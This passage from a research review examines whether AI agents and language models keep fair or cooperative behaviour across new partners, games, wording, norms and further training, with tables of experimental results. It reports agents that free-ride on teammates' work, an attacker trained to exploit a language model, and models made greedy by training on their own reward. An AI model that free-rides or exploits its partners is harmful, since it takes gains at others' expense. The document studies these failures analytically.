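Lu and colleagues then tested the copies on problems unlike those in the examples. In the first, a self-driving car has to kill either its passengers or a larger number of pedestrians. With one passenger and ten pedestrians, all three models always judged it right to sacrifice the passenger. They differed more when asked to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely they were to buy a car that saves the most lives, if they would be riding in it with either a family member or a coworker. The selfish copy averaged 20 with the family member and 88 with the coworker, compared with 66 and 67 for the Kantian copy and 66 and 71 for GPT-4o.

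These results are weak evidence that either formula carried over to the new problem. The buyer is in the car in both cases, so a selfish buyer should want a car that protects its passengers. But the selfish copy rated that car 0 in one case and about 1 in the other, a difference that Lu and colleagues interpret as self-interest responding to higher stakes. The Kantian copy was consistent, but GPT-4o was nearly as consistent without the extra training.

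In the second problem, two copies of the same model set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. Each pair completed three runs with each of two prompts. The price would be 1.47 if each firm maximised its own profit in a single round, and 1.93 if one owner controlled both. The average prices in the last 20 rounds were as follows.

| | Prompt stressing long-run profit | Prompt suggesting undercutting |
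|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.84 | 1.53 |
| Selfish copy | 1.73 | 1.48 |
| Kantian copy | 1.64 | 1.44 |

The formula used to train the Kantian copy favours high prices. A firm whose rival always matches its price earns the most at 1.93. If each firm gives equal weight to this case and to its profit against an independent rival, both charge about 1.71 in a single round. The Kantian copy charged less than that under both prompts, so the formula is unlikely to explain its lower prices, although Lu and colleagues consider its low price under the second prompt consistent with Kantian preferences. Two firms that each considered what would happen if the other did the same would overcharge their customers, whom the formula leaves out.

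The change in how the copies responded to cooperation was large for such a small set of examples. Vinitsky and colleagues' agents needed tens of millions of steps of live play, but they started from nothing, whereas GPT-4o had already learned from a vast amount of text. The effects outside the prisoner's dilemma, however, were hard to predict from the formulas. The examples also reduced the opponent to three fixed percentages, so the copies could not learn that a real opponent behaves differently.

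### Learning from people's choices or a model's reasoning

Developers can also train a model on the choices people make. Lu and colleagues mention Centaur, which Binz and colleagues fine-tuned on large records of human behaviour to predict what people do in many kinds of task. Lu and colleagues also cite Gao and colleagues, who found that light fine-tuning did not make models' choices generally human-like, even in a simple game about how much money to request.

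Imitating people accurately would not necessarily make a model fairer. In Lu and colleagues' comparison, people proposed uneven splits about half the time and repaid cooperation 31 percent of the time. A model that copied them faithfully would be less generous than GPT-4o.

An and Du trained a small Qwen model, with 4 billion parameters, on reasoning as well as choices. They used 680 two-option moral dilemmas from a set on which human annotators had disagreed. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, reasoned through each dilemma from utilitarian, deontological and virtue-based viewpoints, and picked an option under each viewpoint. An and Du then rewarded the Qwen model for matching both the choice and the style of reasoning.

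On dilemmas held out of training, the score for agreement with utilitarian choices rose by 0.757 and the score for deontological choices by 0.450, on a scale from 0 to 1. The scoring can magnify small differences between the frameworks, so these figures are not shares of answers. The test dilemmas came from the same collection as the training ones, so An and Du's objection that the tests in earlier work resembled the training partly applies to their own work. Each dilemma ends with the model's choice, so the model can't learn from this training how the people affected would respond.

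### People who know that they are training an AI

People may act differently when they know they are training an AI, so even accurate records of their choices can misrepresent how they ordinarily behave. In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) had 213 online participants respond to 24 ultimatum offers of between $1 and $6 out of $10. The researchers told 110 participants that their choices would train an AI they would meet in a later session, and this group refused more offers of $1 to $3 than the others did.

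Participants who refused low offers might have been giving up money to get better offers from the AI later. In a second experiment with about 335 participants, Treiman and colleagues therefore told one group that only other people would meet the AI. This group refused about as many low offers as the group that expected to meet it, and both refused more than participants who had heard nothing about training. *TRIADS-funded group studies how AI changes human behavior*, an article from Washington University in St. Louis, where the researchers work, reports similar results from a later version in which nobody in the study would meet the AI.

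Participants received 5 percent of their earnings from one randomly chosen round, so refusing $3 cost them at most 15 cents. It is unclear whether people would be as willing to teach an AI fairness if it cost them more.

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments and finds that people who had trained an AI continued to behave differently when they repeated the task, even though the researchers told them that their choices would no longer train one. Treiman and colleagues conclude that the behaviour had become a habit, though participants may also have wanted to be consistent. A developer therefore can't be sure of recovering people's ordinary behaviour just by telling them that the training has ended.

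In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), participants trained an AI to accept or reject offers. Some expected the AI to respond to their own proposals later, so they could have earned more, both immediately and later, by accepting low offers and teaching it to be lenient. They still rejected unfair offers, which counts against the idea that people refuse only to get better treatment for themselves. Treiman and colleagues conclude that participants relied more on intuition than deliberation, but someone could also decide after careful thought that an AI should reject unfair offers.

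A small change in which offers people refuse can greatly change what a program infers about them. Suppose a man normally accepts any offer of at least 2 out of 10, but insists on at least 3 while he is training an AI. Under the Fehr–Schmidt formula, his apparent α, which measures his dislike of having less than the other player, rises from 0.33 to 0.75. A program using the higher value would wrongly predict that he normally refuses an offer of 2.5. A responder trained to copy his choices would also refuse that offer, losing deals he would have accepted.

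Whether this is an error depends on what the developer wants to know. Choices people make without an AI in mind are better for predicting which offers they will accept, but the choices they make while training an AI may be better evidence of how they think an AI should behave.

However, people don't always use this influence to promote fairness. In WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Treiman warns that other people might have different agendas from her participants. In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. As Treiman and colleagues recount in their 2023 paper, users deliberately taught it to post racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft had to shut down its account within 16 hours.

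## How well learned fairness holds up in new conditions

An agent that acts fairly in training may stop when conditions change. Six tests cover the most likely changes. In the examples, an agent has learned to split 10 units evenly with one partner.

| Test | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | The partner tries to take as much as it can | A partner that always demands 9 |
| Unfamiliar partners | The partner behaves unlike those in training, though it may not be hostile | A responder that accepts anything |
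| New games | The rules or payoffs | Three players instead of two |
| New wording | Only the description | The units become wages in a story about a shop |
| Changed conditions or norms | The surroundings, or what the group expects | A group that gives more to whoever did the work |
| Further training | The agent itself | Later training to earn as much as possible |

### New wording

Language models cooperate more when a story makes cooperation the decent thing to do. In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) had nine models play a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a repeated two-player public goods game. In a public goods game, players pay into a common pot, the pot grows by a fixed factor, and everyone gets an equal share, including those who paid nothing.

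Each game had a neutral version and three story versions. In one story, two business partners had signed a contract to report their earnings truthfully and pool them. The other two were about rival companies, which chose whether to protect users' privacy in one and whether to pay for cleaner production in the other. The prompts gave the models no explicit goal.

The table shows six of the nine models. Cooperation is the share of rounds in which a model cooperated or, in the public goods game, the share of its money it contributed. A payoff of 0 is the lowest the model could have earned given the other player's moves, and 100 is the highest.

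| | Cooperation, neutral | Cooperation, stories | Payoff, neutral | Payoff, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.8 | 76.3 | 67.7 | 24.4 |
| GPT-4o | 20.1 | 68.1 | 79.8 | 32.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0 | 55.8 | 66.3 | 43.1 |
| o3-mini | 20.1 | 46.9 | 80.0 | 53.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.7 | 15.3 | 99.5 | 83.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.0 | 7.9 | 100 | 91.5 |

Most models cooperated most in the contract story and least in the privacy story. Breaking the contract hurts only the other player, while violating privacy hurts people outside the game, so who gets hurt cannot alone explain the difference. Backmann and colleagues suggest that cooperation depended on whether the story made the players partners or competitors.

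Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning had little effect. Backmann and colleagues wrote three paraphrases for each of two versions of the experiment and gave them to GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. Cooperation rates differed from those under the original wording by an average of 1.8 percentage points. This was a small test, and a model that nearly always defects has little room to change.

### Exploiters

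Half of the opponents in these averages always cooperated and half always defected, so a model that responded to the moral story also became easier to exploit. In some versions, the game ended early if the model's payoff fell below a threshold. When GPT-4o faced a choice that could put it below the threshold, it stayed above every time in the neutral games but only 54 percent of the time in the stories.

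Claude 3.7 Sonnet came closest to reciprocity, matching its opponent's previous move about 76 percent of the time. A model that always defects would match these opponents half the time.

Backmann and colleagues count every defection as a moral failure, including retaliation. Tit-for-tat would therefore score only slightly above 50 percent in their prisoner's dilemma. Whether retaliation is unfair depends on whom it harms. A partner who breaks a contract has little reason to complain if the other side stops honouring it, but a company that pollutes in response to a rival's pollution also harms people who did nothing wrong.

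A partner that always defects is a mild test because it doesn't look for weaknesses. Piche and colleagues trained an attacker that did, and it learned to exploit GPT-OSS-120B but to cooperate with an Advantage Alignment agent.

### Longer reasoning

A model can also become less generous when it reasons for longer about the same question. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had GPT-4o play a single public goods game with four players, in which the pot was doubled and split equally. A player who contributes 100 points gets only 50 back from that contribution, but if all four contribute 100, each ends up with 200.

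GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered directly, and in 33 percent when it first worked through 15 steps. Asking it to reconsider its first answer also cut its cooperation rate by more than half. The content of the steps may have mattered as well as their number, because GPT-4o wrote them itself. In one trial, the last step was to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest", which amounts to an instruction to keep the money.

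Li and Shirado then compared ordinary models with reasoning models from the same companies, with 100 trials for each game.

| | Share given in dictator game (%) | Cooperation in prisoner's dilemma (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.6 | 95 |
| o1 | 42.0 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47.3 | 96 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 29.7 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 48.8 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 27.6 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.0 | 100 |
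| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 32.1 | 96 |

The dictator game is the better evidence about fairness because the recipient cannot respond. Every reasoning version gave less than its non-reasoning counterpart, but in most pairs the companies had also trained the two models differently. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a cleaner comparison because extended thinking can be turned on or off in the same model. It gave away 9 points less with extended thinking on, but its cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma hardly changed.

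When four models played ten rounds together, all-o1 groups earned 740 points on average and all-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding. Over the rounds, GPT-4o cooperated less and o1 cooperated more, so the gap between them narrowed. In groups with two of each, cooperation began at 57.5 percent and ended below 50.

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, found a similar gap in a longer game. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds, choosing in each whether to join a group whose members could reward and punish one another. Llama-3.3-70B contributed an average of 18.7 out of 20 tokens, GPT-4o 13.7, and the reasoning model o1-mini 5.4. People in the experiment that inspired this one contributed 18.3.

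One reasoning model, o3-mini, contributed more when it reasoned more, giving 9.3 tokens at low effort, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. Despite contributing more, the high-effort agents earned only about 37 tokens per round, less than the 40 they would have got if nobody had contributed or punished. Punishment probably accounts for the loss, since each unit took 1 token from the punisher and 3 from the target.

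### What newer models do

All these models date from 2025 or earlier. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent ones, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. In single-round dilemmas, the newer models nearly always defected. Gemini 3 Flash did so even when it answered without reasoning. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that companies now train all their models on text produced by reasoning models, which would explain why the gap between reasoning and non-reasoning models has closed.

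However, the prompts told every model to maximise its own points. A model that follows this instruction should defect in a prisoner's dilemma played once, even if it would otherwise be generous. Despite this instruction, GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games. The newer models may therefore be better at following instructions rather than less generous. A dictator game with no stated goal would help separate these explanations.

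### Unfamiliar partners

Agents that train together can get used to each other's habits. Melting Pot, a suite of games that Leibo and colleagues released in 2021, tests for this by placing trained agents among unfamiliar partners. It includes versions of Cleanup and Harvest.

Tewolde and colleagues ran a comparable test in which six language models played four games, in every possible combination of models. The games were the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, a trust game and the traveller's dilemma, in which two players each name a price and whoever names the lower one earns a bonus at the other's expense. The researchers then added rules that can make cooperation worthwhile for selfish players. On the scale below, 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 if everyone cooperates.

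| Added rule | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| None | 0.07 |
| New partner each round, with the records of the partner and its earlier partners | 0.23 |
| New partner each round, with only the partner's own record | 0.32 |
| Same partner each round | 0.59 |
| A mediator that plays for those who ask it to | 0.70 |
| A contract that sets payments between players | 0.80 |

A contract works by changing what each move is worth. In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose the players agree that a lone defector must give the cooperator 2. Defecting against a cooperator is then worth 1 instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector is worth 2 instead of 0, so each player does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

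In theory, each of these rules can sustain full cooperation, but the models made poor use of reputations. When a partner had just defected, they defected 80 to 100 percent of the time. They also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record yet. Helping would not benefit an agent for long in such a group, because a good record brings no reward.

The rules that raised the average payoff did not always spread the gains evenly. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56 and GPT-4o 0.45. The figure for Claude is very uncertain, but the gap between Gemini and GPT-4o is large. When models kept the same partner each round, all six averaged between 0.50 and 0.65. When Tewolde and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify the reasons models gave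 for their moves, dislike of inequality almost never came up.

They also simulated a population in which users switch to the models that earn the most. Average payoffs rose to at least 0.99 with repeated partners, mediators or contracts, and fell to 0.02 without any added rule. This kind of cooperation can survive a change of partners, but only while the rules make it profitable.

### New games

Behaviour learned in one game transfers most easily to games that resemble it. The models that Tennant and colleagues trained with moral rewards behaved the same way in similar games, while the copies of GPT-4o that Lu and colleagues trained often did not follow the formulas they were trained on outside the prisoner's dilemma.

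Experience of one game can also make a model play another worse. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) put four language models through a curriculum of increasingly complex games. The models began with a three-round, two-player prisoner's dilemma, then played a four-player version, a three-round public goods game and finally a ten-round public goods game with punishment. After each stage, Claude Opus 4.1 read the record and wrote strategic lessons, which Madmoun and Lahlou added to the next prompts. They did not change the models' weights.

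| Preparation for the final game | Average payoff in the final game |
|---|---|
| None | 211.7 |
| Three-round public goods game only | 199.0 |
| Same games in random order | 182.0 |
| Full curriculum | 153.6 |
| Full curriculum with neutral lessons | 251.1 |

The full curriculum cut payoffs by 27.4 percent. In the early games, defecting was the selfish player's best move, and the agents were told in their lessons to expect defection. Some then defected from the first round of the final game, even though it lasted ten rounds and allowed punishment, which gave them much better reason to cooperate. Madmoun and Lahlou call this "learned pessimism" and found it in 62 percent of the reasoning they classified after the full curriculum.

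With neutral lessons, such as advice to consider the options carefully, pessimism appeared in less than 5 percent of the reasoning, and payoffs were higher than with no preparation. So the strategic lessons, not the games themselves, caused the pessimism and lower payoffs. Madmoun and Lahlou report a cooperation rate of 0 percent after both kinds of lesson, so the difference in payoffs must come from something this rate doesn't measure, such as partial contributions or the cost of punishment.

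They contrast the curriculum with communication, which worked very well in a different game, the stag hunt. Players do best if they all hunt the stag, but anyone who hunts it without enough help gets nothing. Four different models never cooperated without communicating, but when each could send one word first, they cooperated 96.7 percent of the time. A stag hunt is easier than a social dilemma, however, because nobody gains by letting down a group that is cooperating, so the players only need to know what the others will do.

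In the public goods game with punishment, one-word messages raised contributions from 48 to 71 percent but cut payoffs by 31 percent, from 184.4 to 127.5, a slightly larger loss than the curriculum caused. Agents that announced they would cooperate became targets for exploitation and punishment. When Madmoun and Lahlou raised the pot's multiplier from 1.6 to 4, messages brought contributions to 100 percent and slightly increased payoffs. The experiment therefore doesn't show that sending messages is generally better than learning from earlier games.

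### Changed conditions and norms

In NormGym, the strongest models mostly kept to a norm they had learned in a café when they moved to a bank or a library. The norm and the basic workings of the world stayed the same.

Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSocialJax*, changed those workings by adding hidden rules to Cleanup and Harvest. In Cleanup, agents have to find out which pairs of tools remove which kinds of waste, and in Harvest, an apple's colour and ripeness determine how much it is worth and how fast it grows back. Teams of five played five trials of up to 400 steps on the same map, and each agent carried its own notes from one trial to the next. Guo and colleagues tested each of eight models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, on only three maps per game.

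They measured how widely a team shared the cleaning with an effective number of cleaners:

effective number = 1 / (sum of each agent's squared share of the cleaning)

The number is 5 if all five agents each do a fifth of the cleaning, and about 2.7 if one does half and two others do a quarter each. For nearly every model, it fell from trial to trial. A fall can be harmless if the agents are specialising, and the teams of Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 kept up their total cleaning and earnings. The teams of GPT-6 Sol and three other models cleaned and earned less, which looks like free-riding.

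The agents' notes show how they learned to free-ride. In one trial, a GPT-6 Luna agent recorded that it had eaten 39 apples without cleaning. Another copy on the same team had cleared 49 patches of waste and eaten nothing. Each agent saw only its own score, and according to the prompt, only the apples it ate itself would count. The copies started out identical, but one learned from its own experience that it benefited from leaving the work to others.

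No team kept its orchard alive for a whole trial of Harvest. The Claude Opus 5.5 team came closest, because its agents left apples on the trees so that more would grow. But from the third trial on, almost all of them concluded that the other agents would eat any apples they left.

Guo and colleagues also put five different models in one team. In Cleanup, Claude Opus 5.5 did a growing share of the cleaning and earned far less than it had among copies of itself. The models that cleaned least gained the most. The team still collected more apples than any single-model team except Claude's. In Harvest, Claude stopped leaving apples to regrow, and the orchard died as quickly as it did with the other models.

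In Hughes and colleagues' version, one agent could make the harvest sustainable, but it could fine the others 50 points. In Guo and colleagues' version, an agent can only send another back to its starting area and freeze it for 12 steps. One Claude agent noted that doing this once or twice had not stopped the worst offender. An agent that harvests with restraint may need a stronger penalty, or more partners willing to use one.

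### Searching for unfair outcomes

Averages can hide situations in which one agent gets almost nothing. Wang and Xie (2026), in *FairTest*, search for such situations in teams of trained agents. They measure how even the rewards are with Jain's fairness index:

index = (sum of rewards)² / (number of agents × sum of squared rewards)

The fairness index is 1 when three agents receive equal rewards. Rewards of 5, 5 and 0 give 10² / (3 × 50) = 0.67, and if one agent gets everything, the index is 0.33. Wang and Xie count an episode as a failure if the index is at or below a threshold of 0.67 or 0.80, depending on the task.

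FairTest starts with ordinary runs and keeps those in which the agents were nearly indifferent between actions and which a second program predicts will be unfair. It then changes the agents' positions and speeds at a random moment in each run, replays the run from there, and repeats the process with the most promising results. Wang and Xie applied it to teams of three agents that had to cover landmarks, gather food or chase prey.

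In 18,000 randomly chosen runs, about 0.5 percent of the landmark episodes were failures, compared with 2 to 5 percent of the chases and 26 percent of the food-gathering episodes. FairTest found far more failures than random testing did. In the landmark task, it found an average of 1,127 failures for one of the two training methods, while random testing found 84.

The size of this advantage is doubtful. Wang and Xie say that FairTest had the same budget of 18,000 episodes, but its three rounds each start with 7,500 candidate runs, or 22,500 in total. In the food-gathering task, FairTest reported about 20,000 failures, which is also more than the budget.

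An uneven result is also not always unfair. In the food-gathering task, one agent is as strong as the other two together, so it might deserve a larger share. Wang and Xie's teams had trained only to maximise their total reward, so their failures show what such training leaves out, not how easily an agent loses fairness it has learned. The same search could test agents trained to be fair, such as those of Woodgate and colleagues.

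### Further training

Further training can remove a model's fair habits. Piche and colleagues trained language models to maximise their own rewards in the prisoner's dilemma, and the models lost their initial tendency to cooperate. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, training GPT-4o on 400 examples of selfish play was enough to stop it from reciprocating cooperation.

In both cases, the new training rewarded or demonstrated selfish play in a game of this kind. The effect of training unrelated to sharing is less clear. The gap between ordinary and reasoning models suggests that training on mathematics or programming might make a model less generous, but the two kinds of model differ in other ways too. A direct test would measure how much one model gives in a dictator game before and after such training.

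### Comparing the routes

The table shows results for four ways of learning. "Not tested" means only that none of the experiments discussed so far included that test.

| | Exploiters | Unfamiliar partners | New games | New wording | Changed conditions or norms | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live play | Piche and colleagues: an attacker learned to cooperate | Piche and colleagues: lost little to greedy agents, took more than half from cooperators | Madmoun and Lahlou: lessons from earlier games lowered payoffs | Not tested | Li and colleagues: models mostly carried a norm to new places | Not tested |
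| Designed reward in live play | Piche and colleagues: agents rewarded for the joint total kept giving to greedy ones | Baker: agents defected more against a constant defector than a constant cooperator | Tennant and colleagues: behaviour carried over to similar games | Not tested | Mohamed and colleagues: a similar reward failed in another version of Harvest, after new training | Vinitsky and colleagues: earnings fell when classifiers kept training |
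| Demonstrations | Lu and colleagues: the Kantian copy nearly always answered defection with defection | Not tested | Lu and colleagues: choices often departed from the formula | Not tested | Li and colleagues: at most 13.7 percent success with new norms | Not tested |
| Preference data | Piche and colleagues: an attacker exploited GPT-OSS-120B | Tewolde and colleagues: newer models mostly defected unless cooperation paid | Li and Shirado: DeepSeek-V3 shared in one game and defected in another | Backmann and colleagues: moral stories had a large effect, paraphrases a small one | Guo and colleagues: no team kept its orchard alive | Piche and colleagues: training for own reward made models greedy |

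The last row is the fullest because anyone can test a finished language model, but it provides the least evidence about the learning method it covers. Developers train these models on ordinary text, demonstrations and ratings, and often on problems with checkable answers, so nobody can attribute the results to preference data alone. Two entries in the first row also involve language models that learned from play through their prompts, without changes to their weights.

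None of these experiments changes only the way of learning while keeping the model, the game and the amount of training the same. This matters because results for a single model vary widely between experiments. GPT-4o cooperated in 95 percent of Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemmas and about half of Tewolde and colleagues', but it averaged 20 percent in Backmann and colleagues' neutral games. DeepSeek-V3 contributed in 23 percent of Li and Shirado's public goods games, yet gave up 72 percent of its tokens in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' version, where agents could reward and punish each other. Variation this large across prompts, opponents and rules could easily hide a difference between the two ways of learning, or create the appearance of one.

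Measures of fairness conflict with each other. An agent that retaliates does well on a test of resistance to exploiters but badly on one that counts every defection as immoral. An agent that always gives half would look fair in a dictator game, but might keep giving to a partner that gives nothing back.

For a controlled comparison, researchers could train four copies of one model on a game such as Trust-and-Split. The first would play for its own reward, and the second would play with a reward for equal shares. The third would imitate records of fair games, and the fourth would train on ratings of the same records. All four would then take the six tests. The researchers would still have to decide what counts as an equal amount of training, since a thousand games, a thousand records and a thousand ratings need different amounts of computation and carry different amounts of information.

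## Unfair groups and demonstrators who disagree

An agent can apply an unfair norm consistently with new partners, in new games and under new wording. The pupils in Liu and colleagues' study copied unfair peers, and AI systems can do the same, whether they learn from interaction with other agents or from demonstrations.

### How an unfair split becomes stable

Suppose Alice and Bob each claim part of 10 units at the same time. If the claims add up to 10 or less, both get what they claimed. Otherwise, both get nothing. If both claim 5, neither can gain by being the only one to change their claim. But the same is true if Alice claims 8 and Bob claims 2. Bob would lose his 2 units by asking for 3, and Alice has no reason to ask for less.

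Now suppose there are many players in two groups, blue and green, and that blue players often claim 8 when they meet green ones. To keep things simple, blue players claim either 5 or 8, and green players claim either 2 or 5. The blue player's payoff comes first.

| | Green claims 2 | Green claims 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Blue claims 5 | 5 and 2 | 5 and 5 |
| Blue claims 8 | 8 and 2 | 0 and 0 |

A green player always gets 2 by claiming 2, so claiming 5 is better only if more than 40 percent of blue players claim 5. A blue player always gets 5 by claiming 5, so claiming 8 is better only if more than 62.5 percent of green players claim 2.

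If 30 percent of blue players claim 5 and 80 percent of green players claim 2 at the start, learners on both sides will move towards the 8–2 split. If the figures are 60 and 50 percent, they will move towards the even split. The rules and payoffs are the same in both cases, so the norm a learner ends up with depends on how the others were already playing.

Disliking inequality limits how unfair a stable norm can be. Under the Fehr–Schmidt formula, a green player with an α above a third would rather both players get nothing than take 2 while a blue player gets 8. In Fehr and Schmidt's suggested population, 70 percent of responders would refuse that split, so claiming 8 would earn less on average than an equal split. But 90 percent would accept 3.5 units out of 10. A selfish blue player who claims 6.5 would therefore average about 5.9, more than the 5 from an equal split, so a milder unfair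 norm could survive even among people who dislike having less.

A record of games from the 8–2 population contains no refusals. A program that copies the blue players will claim 8 units from green players. A program that infers rewards may assign green players a low α because they accept the split. They may well prefer 2 units to nothing without considering the split fair. Ratings might not correct the mistake if the raters grew up with the same norm.

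### Reputation in a divided group

Rules for labelling donors good or bad may treat groups differently. Smit and Santos cite a field experiment in which Airbnb hosts were less likely to accept guests with distinctively African American names.

Smit and Santos (2024) studied a donation game in which a majority group makes up 90 percent of the population. Helping costs the donor 1 and gives the recipient 5. A donor's decision can depend on the recipient's label and on whether the recipient belongs to the donor's own group. The rule that labels the donor afterwards can depend on the same two facts. There are 256 possible rules, and each group can follow one of 16 strategies, which gives 65,536 combinations. Smit and Santos checked whether an agent in either group could gain by switching strategy.

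| Majority's strategy | Minority's strategy | Combinations | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never helps | Never helps | 256 | 256 |
| Ignores group | Ignores group | 2,304 | 18 |
| Depends on group | Never helps | 3,072 | 68 |
| Depends on group | Depends on group | 36,864 | 10 |

No other combination was stable. If the majority never helps anyone, the minority can't sustain cooperation even among its own members. But the majority can keep cooperating if the minority never helps anyone.

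A rough calculation explains the difference. A donor keeps her label until she is next a donor, and on average she is a recipient once in between. If the majority never helps, a minority agent's good label is useful only when she meets a minority donor, which happens a tenth of the time. The label is then worth at most 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, less than the 1 she gives up by helping. For a majority agent who gets help only from her own group, a good label is worth up to 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. Minority agents can therefore defect because they are too few to reward each other enough, even if they don't differ in character from the majority.

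Smit and Santos measured fairness as the average payoff of the worse-off group divided by that of the better-off group, so a population in which nobody helps anyone counts as perfectly fair. Rules that ignored group identity scored high on fairness but did not always produce much cooperation. Rules that used group identity could favour the majority, but some produced both fairness and a lot of cooperation.

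The rules that did best on both counts used either Stern Judging or Simple Standing to judge interactions within groups, and either one to judge interactions between groups. Both let donors refuse bad recipients without penalty. As long as one of them governed interactions within groups, a stricter rule for dealings with outsiders hardly reduced cooperation. Image Scoring, which penalises every refusal, caused cooperation to collapse when used within groups.

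A designer can't predict how fairly a population will treat its groups just by checking whether the rule mentions those groups, because the outcome also depends on which strategies the agents settle on.

### Two ideas of a fair deal

Agents can fail to cooperate even when each wants a fair deal. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, by Stastny, Riché and colleagues, considers companies that train their agents separately and then let them bargain.

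Some deals are hard to defend by any impartial standard. If one deal pays Alice 15 and Bob 10, and another pays them 1 and 11, the second has a lower total, a larger gap and a lower payoff for whoever gets less. In other cases, impartial standards conflict. Suppose one plan pays Alice 4 and Bob 1, another pays each of them 2, and they get nothing unless their agents choose the same plan. The first plan has the higher total, but the second is better for the worse-off player. Tossing a coin between the plans gives Alice 3 and Bob 1.5 on average, which maximises the product of their payoffs, a third common standard. If Alice's agent insists on the highest total and Bob's insists on helping the worse-off player, both players get nothing in every round.

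Stastny and colleagues trained agents in four games and tested them with their training partners and with agents from other training runs. They used LOLA, which shapes the other agent's learning, and a version of tit-for-tat for more complex games. The tit-for-tat agent learns a cooperative policy that maximises a chosen measure, such as the total payoff or the total minus a penalty for inequality. It also learns a policy that minimises its partner's reward, and switches to that policy when it detects a defection.

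In the prisoner's dilemma, LOLA agents from different runs cooperated with each other. In a repeated game with two plans like those above, they often failed to coordinate, and both agents received 0 when their plans didn't match. Nobody had given them a standard of fairness. Different pairs had settled on different plans by interacting during training, and each plan worked within its pair but failed with a partner that was used to the other plan.

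Each of these agents was just following its own plan, not punishing the other. Agents did punish each other in a game where two of them collect coins on a grid. They have to pick up some coins together, and these bring the highest total reward but benefit one agent more than the other. Each can pick up other coins alone. By a standard that takes inequality into account, the agent that benefits less should sometimes be allowed to take a coin alone. A tit-for-tat agent trained to maximise the total reward classified some of these moves as defections and retaliated. When punishment is fully effective, neither agent collects anything.

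Stastny and colleagues scored each pair of agents by whichever standard rated its result highest, from 0 for a failure to cooperate to 1 for the best possible result. In both games where agents could disagree about fairness, scores fell somewhat when separately trained agents shared a standard, and sharply when they had different ones.

### Agents that can switch standards

As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues propose giving an agent several acceptable standards. When its partner departs from the expected behaviour, the agent checks whether the partner could be following another standard on the agent's own list. If so, the agent picks again at random from that list. It retaliates only if no standard on the list explains the partner's behaviour. In the game with two plans, coordination failed only when the agents' lists had no standard in common. Scores in the coin game also improved significantly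 if at least one agent was flexible.

But a flexible agent can be exploited. The results below for Alice and Bob use the payoffs from the example above and exclude the rounds that the agents need to settle on a plan.

| | Bob's agent insists on equality | Bob's agent accepts either plan |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's agent insists on the highest total | 0 and 0 | 4 and 1 |
| Alice's agent accepts either plan | 2 and 2 | 3 and 1.5 |

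Alice and Bob's disagreement about fairness has turned into a contest over who gives way. Each does better with a stubborn agent if the other's agent is flexible, but if both choose stubborn agents, they get nothing.

Stastny and colleagues prove a general limit on what an agent can gain by being accommodating. If it does better against partners with other standards than it would under the less favourable of the two agreements, it is no longer playing an equilibrium strategy, so others can exploit it. Their agents knew each other's rewards, but a real agent would have to work out whether its partner had a different idea of fairness or was only claiming to have one.

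### Keeping demonstrators apart

Demonstrators and raters can disagree about fairness. Suppose 60 percent of raters want to split a prize equally and 40 percent want to split it by how much work each person did. A single reward model trained on their choices will score the equal split slightly higher. A language model trained to get the highest score may then always propose the equal split, as if everyone had agreed.

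Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2022), in *MORAL*, developed a method that keeps such views separate. It first uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward function for each demonstrator, then trains an agent on a weighted sum:

reward = w₁ × first demonstrator's reward + w₂ × second demonstrator's reward

The method estimates the weights from a person's comparisons between pairs of the agent's own attempts. It updates its estimate after each answer and picks the pairs that should be most informative about the weights. This lets it correct the trade-off with a few comparisons, which don't have to cover everything about good behaviour.

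Suppose Alice did 70 percent of the work for a prize of 10 units. One demonstrator would give her 5 units and the other 7, and each dislikes any other amount in proportion to the square of its difference from their own. If their dislikes are given nonnegative weights w₁ and w₂ that add up to 1, the share with the lowest weighted total is w₁ × 5 + w₂ × 7. Equal weights give Alice 6 units, and no choice of weights gives her less than 5 or more than 7.

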